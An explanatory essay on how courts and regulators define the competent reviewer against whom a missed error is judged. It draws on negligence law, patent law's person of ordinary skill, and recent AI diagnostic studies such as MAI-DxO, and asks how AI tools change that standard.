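# Judging AI oversight by what a competent reviewer would have caught

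## What it means to say a reviewer should have caught an error

A reviewer checks work before other people rely on it. Auditors check company accounts, second radiologists check scans, and a growing number of people check the output of AI systems, such as code or advice to a patient. When a reviewer misses an error that does harm, a court, regulator or employer has to decide whether the miss was a fault or bad luck. They often decide by asking whether a competent reviewer would have caught the error.

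When a court or regulator asks whether a reviewer should have caught an error, it compares the actual review with how it imagines a competent person would have done the same job. Most of the difficulty lies in describing that person, because a more talented, better equipped or less hurried reviewer would have caught more.

Courts have long used imagined people like the competent reviewer as a standard. In negligence law, the *standard of care* is the level of conduct a person must meet to avoid being negligent, and courts usually set it by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. The classic statement is in the English case of Vaughan v Menlove (1837), which used the caution of a prudent man as the test rather than the defendant's own best judgement. For professionals, the imagined person has the profession's training, so a surgeon is held to the standard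 of competent surgeons. Patent law has a similar figure, the skilled person, whose perspective judges use to decide whether an invention was too obvious to deserve a patent. Traficonte and Armstrong (2024), in *People Having Ordinary Skills in the Arts*, quote a US appeals court that called this figure a "ghost" and told judges to "step backward in time" and into its shoes.

### The five settings

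Skill is the most obvious setting. The hypothetical reviewer might be a beginner, an average practitioner or a leading specialist. Knowledge covers what the reviewer knows about the field and the file under review. Someone who has read a supplier's warning letter will look in places where a colleague who hasn't read it would not. Tools and time count as one setting because a good tool can save hours of reading. A natural default is *ordinary tools*, the equipment and software that competent people in the field normally use.

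Knowledge and tools change, so the judge has to assess the reviewer by what they knew and had available on a particular date, called the *reference date*. This is usually the day of the review. For example, it would be odd to blame a doctor in 2019 for not ordering a test that reached hospitals in 2022.

The remaining setting is a number. Competent people differ from one another, and the same person may catch an error on Tuesday and miss it on Thursday. The imagined review therefore has no single result, only a *detection rate*: the share of reviews of a stated kind, length and toolset that would find a given flaw. Someone must then choose how high that rate has to be before a miss counts as a fault. Put as a formula, a miss is a fault when

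D(skill, knowledge, tools, hours, date) ≥ T

where D is the detection rate for the flaw in question and T is the threshold. Tools and hours appear separately because one can change without the other. The date acts mainly through knowledge and tools, but it has its own place because people argue about it separately.

Courts seldom put a number on T, and everyday language leaves it vague. "A competent reviewer would have caught it" could mean that slightly more than half of competent reviewers would have, or that nearly all of them would. One hint comes from English medical law, where, under the rule in Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor who meets the standard of a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently. A similar rule for missed errors would put T well above one half, because it would excuse a miss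 that a respectable minority of reviewers would also have made.

An invented example shows how easily the verdict can change. An engineering firm pays an outside engineer to check the load calculations for a footbridge. One figure in the spreadsheet is in pounds-force and the rest are in newtons. The engineer spends eight hours on the job in June, using ordinary spreadsheet software, and misses the mistake. If the firm gave the same spreadsheet to 100 experienced engineers on the same terms, 62 of them would find it. With T at 50%, the miss counts as a fault because more than half of them would have caught the mistake.

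| Change to the starting case | D | T | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 50% | Yes |
| Skill: newly qualified engineers | 41% | 50% | No |
| Knowledge: no access to the supplier's data sheets | 29% | 50% | No |
| Time: three hours instead of eight | 35% | 50% | No |
| Date: January, when the engineer took the job, before a trade bulletin warned about this supplier's units | 38% | 50% | No |
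| Threshold: three quarters of reviewers must find it | 62% | 75% | No |

The real engineer's conduct is the same in every row. Two people can agree on everything that happened in June and still disagree about fault because they have pictured different reviewers without noticing.

### Three uses of the imagined reviewer

People use the hypothetical reviewer to write duties in advance, to assign blame afterwards, and to set a target for training or evaluation. A definition of the reviewer that suits one of these purposes can be badly wrong for another.

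A regulator who writes a duty in advance does not know which flaw will turn up, so D has to be an average over the kinds of flaw that reviewers are likely to meet. If reviewers would find too little in three hours, the regulator, unlike a judge, can require eight hours or a better tool without demanding cleverer reviewers. The risk at this stage is that the regulator writes a duty nobody can perform, and reviewers sign off that they have performed it.

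Blame concerns a single flaw, and the people assigning it already know where the flaw was. That knowledge distorts their estimate of D through hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it has happened. Luck also complicates blame. In the footbridge case, 38 of the 100 experienced engineers would have missed the mistake too, and a 50% threshold puts all 38 at fault.

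This is a problem if blame is meant to track carelessness. Suppose careful engineers find the mistake 62% of the time and careless ones 20%. A careless engineer is then only about twice as likely to miss it as a careful one (80% against 38%). If the mistake is easier, so that careful engineers find it 97% of the time and careless ones 60%, a careless engineer is about thirteen times as likely to miss it (40% against 3%). The higher the detection rate among careful reviewers, the stronger a miss tends to be as evidence of carelessness, which is a reason to set T high when someone's licence or livelihood depends on the answer.

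The imagined reviewer can serve as a target when a developer trains an AI system on reviewers' judgements, or scores a review process by planting errors and counting how many are found. No one is being blamed in these cases, so the hypothetical reviewer can be better than any living person. Amplified oversight, for instance, uses AI help to make human judgement of an AI's output as good as if the human understood the reasons behind the output. A low standard does more damage here than a high one, because if the reviewers who supply the training signal regularly miss some type of error, training will reward output that contains it.

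### An AI system that outperforms physicians

For most of its history, people could apply the test by asking competent practitioners what they would have seen. In parts of medicine, AI systems now outperform those practitioners. *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the study the same day. Diagnosis is similar enough to review to be a useful comparison, though it isn't strictly review because the doctor has no finished work to check. When a doctor makes a diagnosis, something is wrong, the evidence is available to whoever asks for it, and a lawyer may later want to know whether the doctor should have found the problem.

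*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design in an earlier version of the study. It uses 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of diagnostic puzzles, published between 2017 and 2025. The participant, a physician or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit, once only, to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole file answers, revealing a finding only when the participant asks for it. If the participant orders a test that the published case never mentions, the model invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the participant was on the wrong track.

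A second language model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or more counts as correct, which roughly means that the patient's treatment would not change. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's pass-or-fail result on five, and in four of those they thought the model had graded too strictly.

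Earlier comparisons between doctors and AI mostly used multiple-choice questions. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, dismissed such tests in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Reviewers face a similar problem when they have to think of requesting the decisive document.

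According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

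The physicians' two scores are close to a direct measurement of one setting in the formula, since access to reference materials raised the detection rate from 22% to 36%. But both scores are averages. An average of 36% could include some cases that almost every physician solves and others that none solves, so it does not show whether a particular doctor should have caught a particular disease.

The comparison also has limits as evidence about hospitals. Microsoft tested individual physicians, while a hospital might assemble a team of specialists for a patient this puzzling. The cases were simulations, and as EconoTimes points out, they did not establish how real patients would fare. But these limits don't justify the old way of choosing a standard of comparison. A general physician with textbooks is a natural model for a hypothetical reviewer in medicine, and the machine found more than twice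 as much on the hard cases.

### Three problems for the test

The first problem is that some flaws may be beyond any human reviewer. If we set the skill in the formula to that of the best living expert and allow a generous number of hours, D is still near zero for such a flaw, so nobody is ever at fault for missing it. If we instead set the skill to that of the AI, D may be near one, and every human who misses the flaw is at fault for lacking the AI's skill. Either way, the test no longer separates careful reviewers from careless ones, which was its purpose.

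Proving what a competent practitioner would have seen is a separate problem. Courts and disciplinary panels usually ask another practitioner, who has to recognise the flaw and then judge how hard it was to find, and who may be able to do only one of these. An example from the *Science* paper, retold in DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), illustrates the difference between recognising a flaw and judging how hard it was to find. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs and easy bruising, with bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, used several tests to look for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and confirmed scurvy.

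Plenty of doctors might miss a case of scurvy. Once somebody suggests it, any doctor can follow the reasoning and a blood test settles the matter. An expert witness could therefore still confirm the error, even if hindsight made their estimate of how easy it was to find unreliable. With a flaw deep inside a long AI-written program, the expert may be unable to follow the explanation even after another AI has pointed to the line. They then can't confirm that it is a flaw, let alone estimate how many colleagues would have spotted it. Nori and colleagues avoided this difficulty because each of their cases came with a published diagnosis, but reviewers ordinarily have no known answer to check against.

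If the ordinary tools of a field include AI, D changes whenever a better model comes into normal use, even where experts can check the answers. On the 2025 version of the benchmark, Nori and colleagues measured 49.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78.6% for its o3, which were released eleven months apart. Suppose a regulator sets T at 60% and takes the average as the detection rate for a typical hard case. The same miss would be excusable if the hypothetical reviewer used GPT-4o but a fault if the reviewer used o3.

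Naming the model would not be enough to fix the standard. MAI-DxO prompts an existing model to play five doctors in turn, including one who argues against the favoured diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests of little value. This raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. The budget also matters. Running on o3, MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at an average cost of $2,397 per case in simulated visits and tests, and 85.5% at $7,184. A rule that holds people to what "a reviewer using AI" would have caught is not definite until someone specifies the model, how it is prompted, the budget and the date.

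## How patent law defines its skilled person, and how the parties fight over it

Patent judges have been describing an imagined competent person for more than 170 years, and a lot of money depends on the details. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Inventors don't need that reward for something a competent engineer would soon have come up with anyway, so patent offices refuse to protect obvious inventions, and courts cancel patents that should not have been granted. An early US case, Hotchkiss v. Greenwood (1851), concerned a doorknob made of clay or porcelain. Doorknobs weren't new, and the Supreme Court thought an ordinary mechanic in the trade, the forerunner of today's skilled person, could have made one from a different material.

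### From the statute to a job description

Congress wrote the skilled person into law in 1952. Section 103 of the US Patent Act bars a patent on an invention if its differences from the prior art are such that the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in ...". Prior art is everything publicly known in the field before the relevant date, which used to be the date of the invention. Golden (2024) explains in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective* that a 2011 amendment replaced it with the effective filing date, which leaves lawyers less to argue about because the application is on record.

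The section does not mention degrees, experience, equipment or working hours, and it sets no threshold. Patent judges treat the skilled person as one individual who either finds the invention obvious or doesn't, rather than counting people as in the footbridge example.

The Supreme Court set out a procedure for judging obviousness in Graham v. John Deere (1966), a case about a clamp that kept ploughs from breaking in rocky soil. A court must work out what the prior art contained, how the claimed invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. It then uses those findings to decide whether the invention was obvious. But the Court made little use of the skill level in judging the clamp. It declared that a skilled person would "immediately see" what to do, and Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen (2022), in *The Ghost in the Patent System*, point out that it never discussed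 that person's technical expertise.

A court first decides which field the skilled person works in, and more than one may be plausible. In a 1967 case about hinges for beehives, the judges decided that the skilled person was an expert in fasteners rather than a beekeeper, because beekeepers use hinges but don't design them. The field also affects which documents count. In 2004 an appeals court let the Patent Office use toothbrush patents against an application for a hairbrush. One judge dissented because she saw no reason for a hairbrush designer to look at toothbrushes.

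Next comes the level of skill. In re GPAC (1995) lists five factors:

- the type of problems that people in the field encounter
- the solutions already in the prior art
- the speed of innovation
- the sophistication of the technology
- the education of people working in the field

An older list, from 1983, also included the inventor's education. The resulting definition usually lists qualifications and years of experience. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) cites a 2021 drug case in which the Patent Office's tribunal accepted a chemist with a doctorate and two years of relevant experience, a master's degree and five years, or a bachelor's degree and seven.

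Creativity is the skilled person's hardest attribute to describe, and for a long time the courts allowed the skilled person very little of it. In Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid (1985), Judge Giles Rich wrote that the skilled person follows conventional wisdom and "is not one who undertakes to innovate". His opinion carried weight because he had helped draft the 1952 Act. Eisenberg objects in *Obvious to Whom?* (2004) that this is circular. If patent holders have more than ordinary skill by definition, then in a field full of them the skilled person must be less skilled than most people who work there. A low standard lets more people obtain patents, which removes them from the pool of "ordinary" practitioners and lowers the standard again.

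The same trap awaits anyone who defines a competent reviewer by excluding the reviewers who catch difficult errors.

### The pedal case

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the skilled person's creativity in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc. et al* (2007), a case about accelerator pedals. In a car with a deep footwell, moving the seat forward is an imperfect way for a short driver to reach the accelerator, so engineers designed adjustable pedals. Meanwhile, carmakers were replacing the cable between the pedal and the engine with electronics, which required a sensor to detect how far the driver had pressed the pedal.

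Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. The position mattered because the wires could wear out if the sensor moved with the pedal. Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence, sued its competitor KSR after KSR added a sensor to an adjustable pedal for General Motors trucks.

Each part of the invention already existed. The earlier Asano patent described an adjustable pedal with a pivot that stayed in place. Other patents put sensors on pedals, and one warned about wires chafing. The trial court decided that combining these parts was obvious. It defined the skilled person as someone with a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent industry experience, who also knew about pedal control systems.

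The Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, disagreed. It used the "teaching, suggestion or motivation" test. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, a challenger had to find some motivation or suggestion to combine the earlier ideas, whether in the prior art, the nature of the problem, or the knowledge of people skilled in the field. The test was meant to stop judges from working backwards from the finished invention to find its pieces. The court often wanted the suggestion documented. In a 2002 case, In re Lee, it had refused to let the Patent Office fill the gap with "common knowledge and common sense".

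In the pedal case, the Federal Circuit reasoned that Asano had been trying to keep the force needed to press the pedal the same in every position, so an engineer who wanted a simpler electronic pedal would have had no particular reason to start with Asano's design.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton." It held that any need known in the field could supply a reason to combine ideas, even if the inventor had a different problem in mind. Familiar objects often have obvious uses beyond their original purpose. In many industries, customer demand drives design more than published articles do, so the lack of a written suggestion may mean only that nobody thought it worth writing down. The market was moving to electronic throttles, which gave a pedal designer a good reason to add a sensor to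 Asano's pedal, and the fixed pivot was an obvious place to put it.

The suggestion test remained a useful guide, but courts could no longer apply it as the only test. The ruling changed what the judges thought the engineer in the case could do, even though the engineer's degree and experience stayed the same.

Dzeguze, in *The Devil in the Details*, calls the Court's reinterpretation of the skilled person unwarranted. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen worry that an appeal to common sense lets judges substitute their own view for the engineer's. They cite some support for this worry from Holte and Sichelman, who found that reliance on "common sense" in obviousness rulings rose from 3% before the decision to about 20% after it. The Federal Circuit has since tightened the rule a little. According to Ni, it held in 2016 that common sense must be supported by evidence and a reasoned explanation.

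### A perfect reader with ordinary insight

Courts presume that the skilled person knows all the prior art in the field, however obscure and in whatever language. This includes patent applications from the day they are filed, even though the Patent Office keeps them secret for 18 months. In a 1966 opinion, a court told judges to picture the inventor in a workshop with every relevant document hanging on the walls. Confidential company files are among the few things the skilled person is not presumed to know.

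No engineer has read all of that, and even the examiner who granted Engelgau's patent didn't have Asano. The law therefore assumes a skilled person who has read far more than any real professional but has only average insight.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen suggest reasons for this, though they complain that the courts have never properly stated them. It encourages inventors to search widely before they start work, and it spares judges an argument about whether an average engineer would have come across each document. Durie and Lemley, in *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions*, want a more realistic skilled person. If obviousness is supposed to identify inventions that would have appeared without the incentive of a patent, then a document that no working engineer would have found is weak evidence that the invention would have appeared anyway.

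They have a point about the purpose of patents, but the arrangement has lasted, and the reasons it works are useful to anyone tempted to imagine a reviewer better than any human.

One reason is that ordinary people can check what the skilled person is assumed to have read, even though no real person could have read it all. A researcher can prove that a document was public on the relevant date, even if it takes six months to find. The remaining question is what an ordinary engineer would have done with the documents, and ordinary engineers can answer that. If the law had given the skilled person ordinary reading and superhuman insight, no engineer could say what that person would have noticed.

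The consequences also differ. An inventor may lose a patent because of an obscure article they never saw, but no court calls them careless for not having read it. A reviewer judged by the same presumption could lose a licence. A regulator could still borrow part of the idea by presuming that a reviewer knew everything in a defined file but had only human judgement. If blame is at stake, the file would have to be short enough to read in the time allowed.

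Patent law gives the skilled person different knowledge for different purposes, at least in principle. A patent must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. For enablement, the skilled person is assumed to know only the documents that were reasonably available. It would make little sense to excuse a patent for leaving out a step that readers could not reasonably have found elsewhere.

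European law uses a similar figure. Article 56 of the European Patent Convention requires an "inventive step", meaning that the invention must not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. The European Patent Office's guidelines describe this person as a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who has access to everything already public and to the normal means for routine work and experiments. The guidelines are more explicit about equipment than the American factors are. They also distinguish what the person already knows, called common general knowledge, from what they would have to look up. The main difference in method is that European examiners ask whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not just whether they could have.

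British judges have been blunter about the skilled person's limits. In Technograph v Mills & Rockley (1972), Lord Reid described a technician who could absorb any number of documents but was "incapable of a scintilla of invention". His view is close to Judge Rich's but quite different from the American position since the pedal case. British and American law can therefore agree on what the skilled person has read and still disagree about how clever that person is.

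### A person or a team

The skilled person normally works alone, which real inventors rarely do. Among US patents from 1850 that Traficonte and Armstrong examined, more than 900 in all, only one had two inventors. By 2022, 75% had at least two and 34% had at least four. More than half of the 2022 patents also fell into several technical categories. (The figures cover patents that at least one later patent cites.)

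A problem that baffles a chemist working alone may be easy for one who can ask a pharmacologist. If courts judge a team's invention by the abilities of a lone individual, they will tend to grant patents for work that an ordinary team would have found easy. Traficonte and Armstrong therefore want judges to imagine "a team having ordinary skills in the arts".

A few judges have treated the skilled person as a team or a member of one, mostly in drug cases. In Indivior v. Dr. Reddy's Laboratories (2019), the Federal Circuit accepted a skilled person who belonged to a team that included someone with experience of making medicinal films. A Delaware court went further in Cephalon v. Slayback Pharma (2020) and defined the skilled person as a team of scientists with doctorates, who could also consult a cancer doctor. In England, Lord Justice Jacob once described such a team as "an assembly of nerds".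 European guidelines expressly allow the skilled person to be a research or production team.

The most useful case for judging reviewers is McCoy v. HEAL Systems (2021), about equipment for separating gas from oil. The Patent Office's tribunal had allowed its hypothetical skilled person, an engineer, to consult an expert. McCoy, the patent holder, objected that this turned a person of ordinary skill into an expert. The Federal Circuit replied that petroleum engineers commonly consult experts, so an ordinary one would too. It added that access to an expert might be inappropriate in a field where people don't routinely consult one.

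The rule could transfer to reviewers almost unchanged. The hypothetical reviewer would be allowed to consult a specialist if real reviewers in that field do. Parties to a patent case have to prove what the practice is. In a 2025 case that Ni describes, a challenger argued that the skilled person should have degrees in both engineering and medicine, but it offered no evidence and lost the point.

Traficonte and Armstrong, though, found no case in which the result depended on whether the judge imagined a person or a team. Some judges write "an individual or team" as if the two were interchangeable. The opinions don't show whether a team's extra members would have left the results unchanged or the judges did not think hard about what those members would have contributed.

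### Why each side wants a different person

Someone challenging a patent's validity usually argues that the skilled person is a highly trained specialist, to whom more things are obvious. The patent owner usually prefers a generalist. In disputes about missed errors, the injured party is in the challenger's position and the reviewer is in the patent owner's.

Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex (2007) shows how much can depend on the choice of skilled person. Daiichi had a patent on treating ear infections with drops of the antibiotic ofloxacin. It told the court that the skilled person was a paediatrician or general practitioner of modest experience. Apotex, which wanted to sell a generic version, proposed a doctor with detailed knowledge of ear disease who was also a pharmaceutical scientist with a doctorate.

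The trial judge sided with Daiichi because family doctors are often the first to treat an ear infection. The Federal Circuit reversed. It looked at the three inventors, who were a university professor specialising in ear, nose and throat medicine, a clinical development manager and a research scientist. Because the invention was a new treatment, the court looked to people who developed treatments. It defined the skilled person as an ear specialist with training in drug formulation, or someone who developed medicines for the ear.

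The choice of skilled person decided the case. An earlier article had reported success with ear drops containing ciprofloxacin, a related antibiotic, but had advised that only ear specialists should use them. The trial judge had discounted the article because a family doctor would not have acted on it. The warning would not have deterred a specialist, so the Federal Circuit held the patent obvious.

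The court's use of the inventors' qualifications is open to criticism. Judge Rich had written in the Standard Oil case that the actual inventor's skill was irrelevant. If an inventor's qualifications raise the standard, a company that hires professors makes its own inventions harder to patent. Judging reviewers carries a similar danger. If a firm assigns its best engineer to a check, that engineer should not face a stricter test than a beginner would.

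The usual positions can also reverse. In Axonics v. Medtronic (2023), a case about implanted wires that stimulate nerves, the patent owner benefited from defining the skilled person's field narrowly. If that person worked only on the sacral nerves near the base of the spine, a document about a nerve in the face would have little relevance. The Patent Office's tribunal accepted this narrow definition, but the Federal Circuit rejected it because the patent claims weren't limited to sacral nerves.

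A reviewer could try the same argument. The footbridge engineer might claim to be a bridge specialist and say that a trade bulletin about a supplier's units was never meant for bridge specialists. Greater specialisation doesn't always make the standard stricter, because it can also reduce the number of documents the person should have known.

### What judges write about the skilled person

The skilled person may decide cases less often than Daiichi suggests. To investigate, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen drew a sample of 690 from 7,053 US court opinions that mention patents and use a phrase such as "ordinary skill" or "skilled in the art". Trained coders read each sampled opinion and recorded which legal questions involved the skilled person and how the court dealt with them. In a check of 200 opinions, the coders agreed about 90% of the time.

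For 500 of the opinions, they also graded how much support the judge gave for findings about the skilled person. "Shallow" opinions gave little or no reasoning or evidence, "moderate" ones gave limited support, and "deep" ones thoroughly discussed what the person would know or do.

| | Trial courts | Appeal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | No more than 3% | No more than 3% |
| Moderate | 12% | 6% |
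| Shallow (the remainder) | At least 85% | At least 91% |

These percentages cover the 318 opinions that made at least one finding about the skilled person. Hardly any used the official list of skill factors. The most common factor, the type of problems in the field, appeared in just over 4% of the opinions.

The Supreme Court's decision in the pedal case changed this only slightly. Opinions referred to the skilled person 1.45 times per thousand words in the five years before the decision and 1.68 times in the five years after. Judges also wrote no more about the skilled person when an invention combined distant fields, though one might expect those cases to need the most careful description. Both results rely on phrase counts, which correlated only moderately with the coders' grades (0.57), so they are weaker evidence than the table.

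Appeal courts overturned a lower court's legal definition of the skilled person in fewer than 1% of cases with a relevant ruling, and its factual findings in 4.5%. They overturned rulings about how the person would behave in 16%. So judges disagree more often about what the skilled person would have done than about the person's qualifications. Knowing that an engineer has a degree and three years' experience is not enough to determine whether they would have combined two patents, or how often they would catch a mistake in a spreadsheet.

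Golden suggests a less damning reason for the short opinions. Lawyers may have decided that other arguments were more likely to win, leaving the judge little to discuss. The study provides some support for this. Its authors located briefs for 101 of the appeals. Of these briefs, 85% mentioned the skilled person, but only 12, from 11 cases, challenged how the lower court had handled the subject. In the pedal case too, the two sides differed little on the engineer's qualifications.

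If that is right, judges are less careless than the table implies, but the details of the skilled person still decide few cases. A judge may also have pictured that person carefully and written only one sentence about it, so an opinion's length doesn't show how the judge reached the result.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen fault the courts for never deciding what the skilled person is for. The skilled person could describe how real engineers behave, or could serve a policy, such as refusing patents for inventions that would have appeared anyway. They want a separate skilled person for each legal question. For obviousness, it would be an active researcher with practical laboratory know-how, and for enablement, a user who relies on the patent's text. Holbrook and Janis (2024), in a reply, doubt the case for separating those two, as does Golden. Whoever is right about patents, the proposal fits the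 problem of missed errors fairly well, because the hypothetical reviewer used as a training target can differ from the one used to assign blame.

### Who can speak for the skilled person

Since the skilled person doesn't exist, the parties hire experts to explain what this person would have thought. In Kyocera Senco v. ITC (2022), the Federal Circuit held that a witness who testifies from the skilled person's point of view must have at least ordinary skill in the field. The agreed definition of that skill included experience in designing powered nailers. Kyocera's expert had advanced engineering degrees but not that experience, so he could not testify from that point of view. A dispute over the level of skill can therefore determine which experts may testify.

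The Federal Circuit was less strict about timing in Osseo Imaging v. Planmeca (2024). Planmeca objected that Osseo's expert had acquired the necessary experience only years after the invention. The court replied that a witness can gain the skill later and still learn what people in the field knew at the earlier date. Otherwise, there would eventually be no qualified witnesses for old patents.

Qualified witnesses can still give bad evidence. Eisenberg notes that each side in a patent case finds an expert to tell the story it needs, and that these experts "know who hired them". By the time they testify, a great deal of money may depend on the outcome. The challenger must also prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard to do with an opinion based on unwritten practical know-how.

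She wants to hear from practitioners because they have that know-how. People who do a job every day know which techniques usually work and which fixes are too trivial to publish. Patent examiners may have had this knowledge once, but it fades after they leave the laboratory. Without it, they may grant patents for things that anyone in the trade would consider routine. She distinguishes this problem from hindsight, which has the opposite effect of making inventions look more obvious than they were. Rules that force judges to rely on documents may reduce hindsight but also exclude practitioners' knowledge.

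Eisenberg proposes that the Patent Office consult working practitioners before it grants a patent, much as a scientific journal consults reviewers. It should avoid the most distinguished people in the field, since those with less distinguished careers can better judge what is ordinary. It should probably pay the practitioners, because volunteers might include competitors hoping to block a rival's application. She would disclose their names and consult them only after the application was public. She also prefers groups that discuss a whole category of inventions to individuals who send in private opinions.

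The obvious objection to outside review is cost, because the Patent Office handles an enormous number of applications, most of which will never matter, and can't easily tell in advance which ones will. Eisenberg accepts this and would use outside review only in selected areas. Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know most about current practice often work for the applicant's competitors. Even so, asking several disinterested practitioners before a dispute begins should produce better evidence than asking two paid ones afterwards. An investigator studying a missed error could go further and give the original file to practitioners who don't know where the flaw is.

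All of these methods depend on finding people who meet the standard. Mandel, a law professor at Temple University, doubts that a judge or juror without technical training can ever judge from the viewpoint of someone more highly trained, and calls the task an "epistemic infeasibility". Expert witnesses are supposed to supply that viewpoint. They can do so in patent cases because the skilled person has only ordinary insight, despite being unusually well read.

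Suppose a regulator instead defined the competent reviewer as someone able to catch the errors that only the best AI systems catch. Under a rule like the one in Kyocera, no human expert would be qualified to testify about what that reviewer would have seen. If the court relaxed the rule, human experts could testify only about what they would have noticed themselves, not what the defined reviewer would have noticed.

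## How patent law adjusts the skilled person to better tools, including AI

Courts can expect more of the skilled person by assuming better equipment rather than greater intelligence. An ordinary biologist today can sequence a gene, which the best biologists of 1960 could not do. Human experts can still testify about what the skilled person could do, because they use the same equipment at work.

AI makes it harder to separate the skilled person's tools from their ability. A judge can assume a better microscope without assuming a more able user, because the user still does the thinking. An AI system that suggests what to try, or where an error might be, does part of the work that the law used to credit to the person's skill.

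### From gene cloning to machine learning

Biotechnology shows how a routine tool raises the standard. In re Deuel (1995) concerned genes for a growth factor. The Federal Circuit held that a general method for isolating genes did not make a particular gene obvious, because a researcher who knew the method still could not have predicted the gene's exact structure. In re Kubin (2009) reached the opposite result. The applicants had isolated the human gene for a protein found on immune cells, but an earlier patent had disclosed the protein, and a standard laboratory manual explained how to clone genes. According to Ni, the court stressed the "well-known and reliable nature" of cloning and sequencing techniques and concluded that they made a formerly unpredictable result predictable.

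Between the two rulings, the Supreme Court also decided the pedal case, which made it easier to reject an invention because it was obvious to try. Kubin is therefore imperfect evidence of how far the tools alone raised the standard. But under its reasoning, a person who applies a reliable method in the usual way gets no credit for the result.

In Pfizer v. Apotex (2007), a case about a blood-pressure drug, the Federal Circuit said that a technique could be routine even if it took "extensive time, money, and effort". A rule for blaming reviewers could hardly copy this, because a reviewer with eight hours cannot run a check that takes six months, even if it might count as routine in patent law.

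English courts have been more generous with equipment. In Genentech's Patent (1989), the court said that judges should "credit the hypothetical team with the best available equipment" and then ask whether the team could have reached the solution with only the limited inventiveness that the law allows it. The court could assume the best equipment because it still limited the team's inventiveness. A faster sequencing machine saves a team months of work, but the team still has to work out which gene to look for. An AI system may well work that out for the team, and then nobody can tell whether the team stayed within the limit.

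The Federal Circuit considered machine learning in AliveCor v. Apple (2025). AliveCor held patents on wearable devices that detect irregular heart rhythms, and Apple argued that earlier publications made them obvious. Those publications described machine learning, though not for exactly the purpose in AliveCor's patents. The court held that the skilled person could apply the technique more generally. The Patent Office's tribunal had already accepted that this person could be part of a team with backgrounds such as computer science, electrical engineering and cardiology.

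Ni concludes from AliveCor that a skilled person in the drug industry can arguably use any published machine-learning algorithm, whatever field it came from. But the engineer in AliveCor builds machine learning into a heart monitor, rather than asking an AI how to design one. The court decided how freely the skilled person may use a known technique, and did not have to decide whether that person may have an AI solve the whole problem.

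### The US patent office asks for advice

On 30 April 2024, in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) asked the public whether the "person" having ordinary skill must be human. It also asked how examiners should determine which AI tools are in common use in a field, and what to do about a model whose training data is newer than the invention.

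In earlier consultations, some people had told the office that AI is not a person and so changes nothing. Many expected AI to raise the level of ordinary skill once conventional systems became widely available, while others warned that AI had not yet reached every field. In 2023, some wanted the office to treat anything an AI contributed as obvious, or at least to presume it obvious until the applicant proved otherwise.

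The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body whose members include more than 125 companies, argued in its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) that existing law is good enough. The association said an AI tool can affect the level of skill if people in the field had access to it and used it frequently when the inventor filed the application. It added that the model must have been available before the filing date, and that neither its training data nor any other material used for its answer may be newer than that date.

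The condition on training data matters because a model trained on accounts of an invention cannot show what people could have done before the invention existed. Likewise, if a model was trained on news reports of the footbridge collapse, its success in finding the units mistake is not evidence that the June review should have caught it.

Drug companies were more hostile. Amgen argued that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill, not ordinary skill. PhRMA, the industry's US trade association, called the use of AI in drug development recent and highly experimental, and pointed out that companies use it unevenly across fields. Amgen owns many patents and PhRMA represents companies that do, so both stand to gain from a low standard. Villasenor, a scholar who shares some of their doubts, adds that the most advanced tools are often too expensive for most inventors.

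Ni replies that low uptake is no reason to exclude AI from the test permanently, and that courts have given the skilled person remarkable tools before, such as the cloning kit in Kubin. This reply works better against PhRMA than against Amgen, because Amgen is worried about a tool that supplies the ideas, and a cloning kit only does what the biologist directs it to do. Ni also argues that if drug companies have AI but the skilled person does not, the companies can use it to generate minor variations on an existing drug and patent each one, which would delay cheaper generic versions.

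In the request, the USPTO also asked whether it still makes sense to presume that the skilled person has read all the prior art, now that people can use machines to publish millions of technical descriptions that no human has looked at. The Intellectual Property Owners Association answered that such a collection often isn't "publicly accessible" in the legal sense, because a diligent practitioner would not expect to find anything useful in it.

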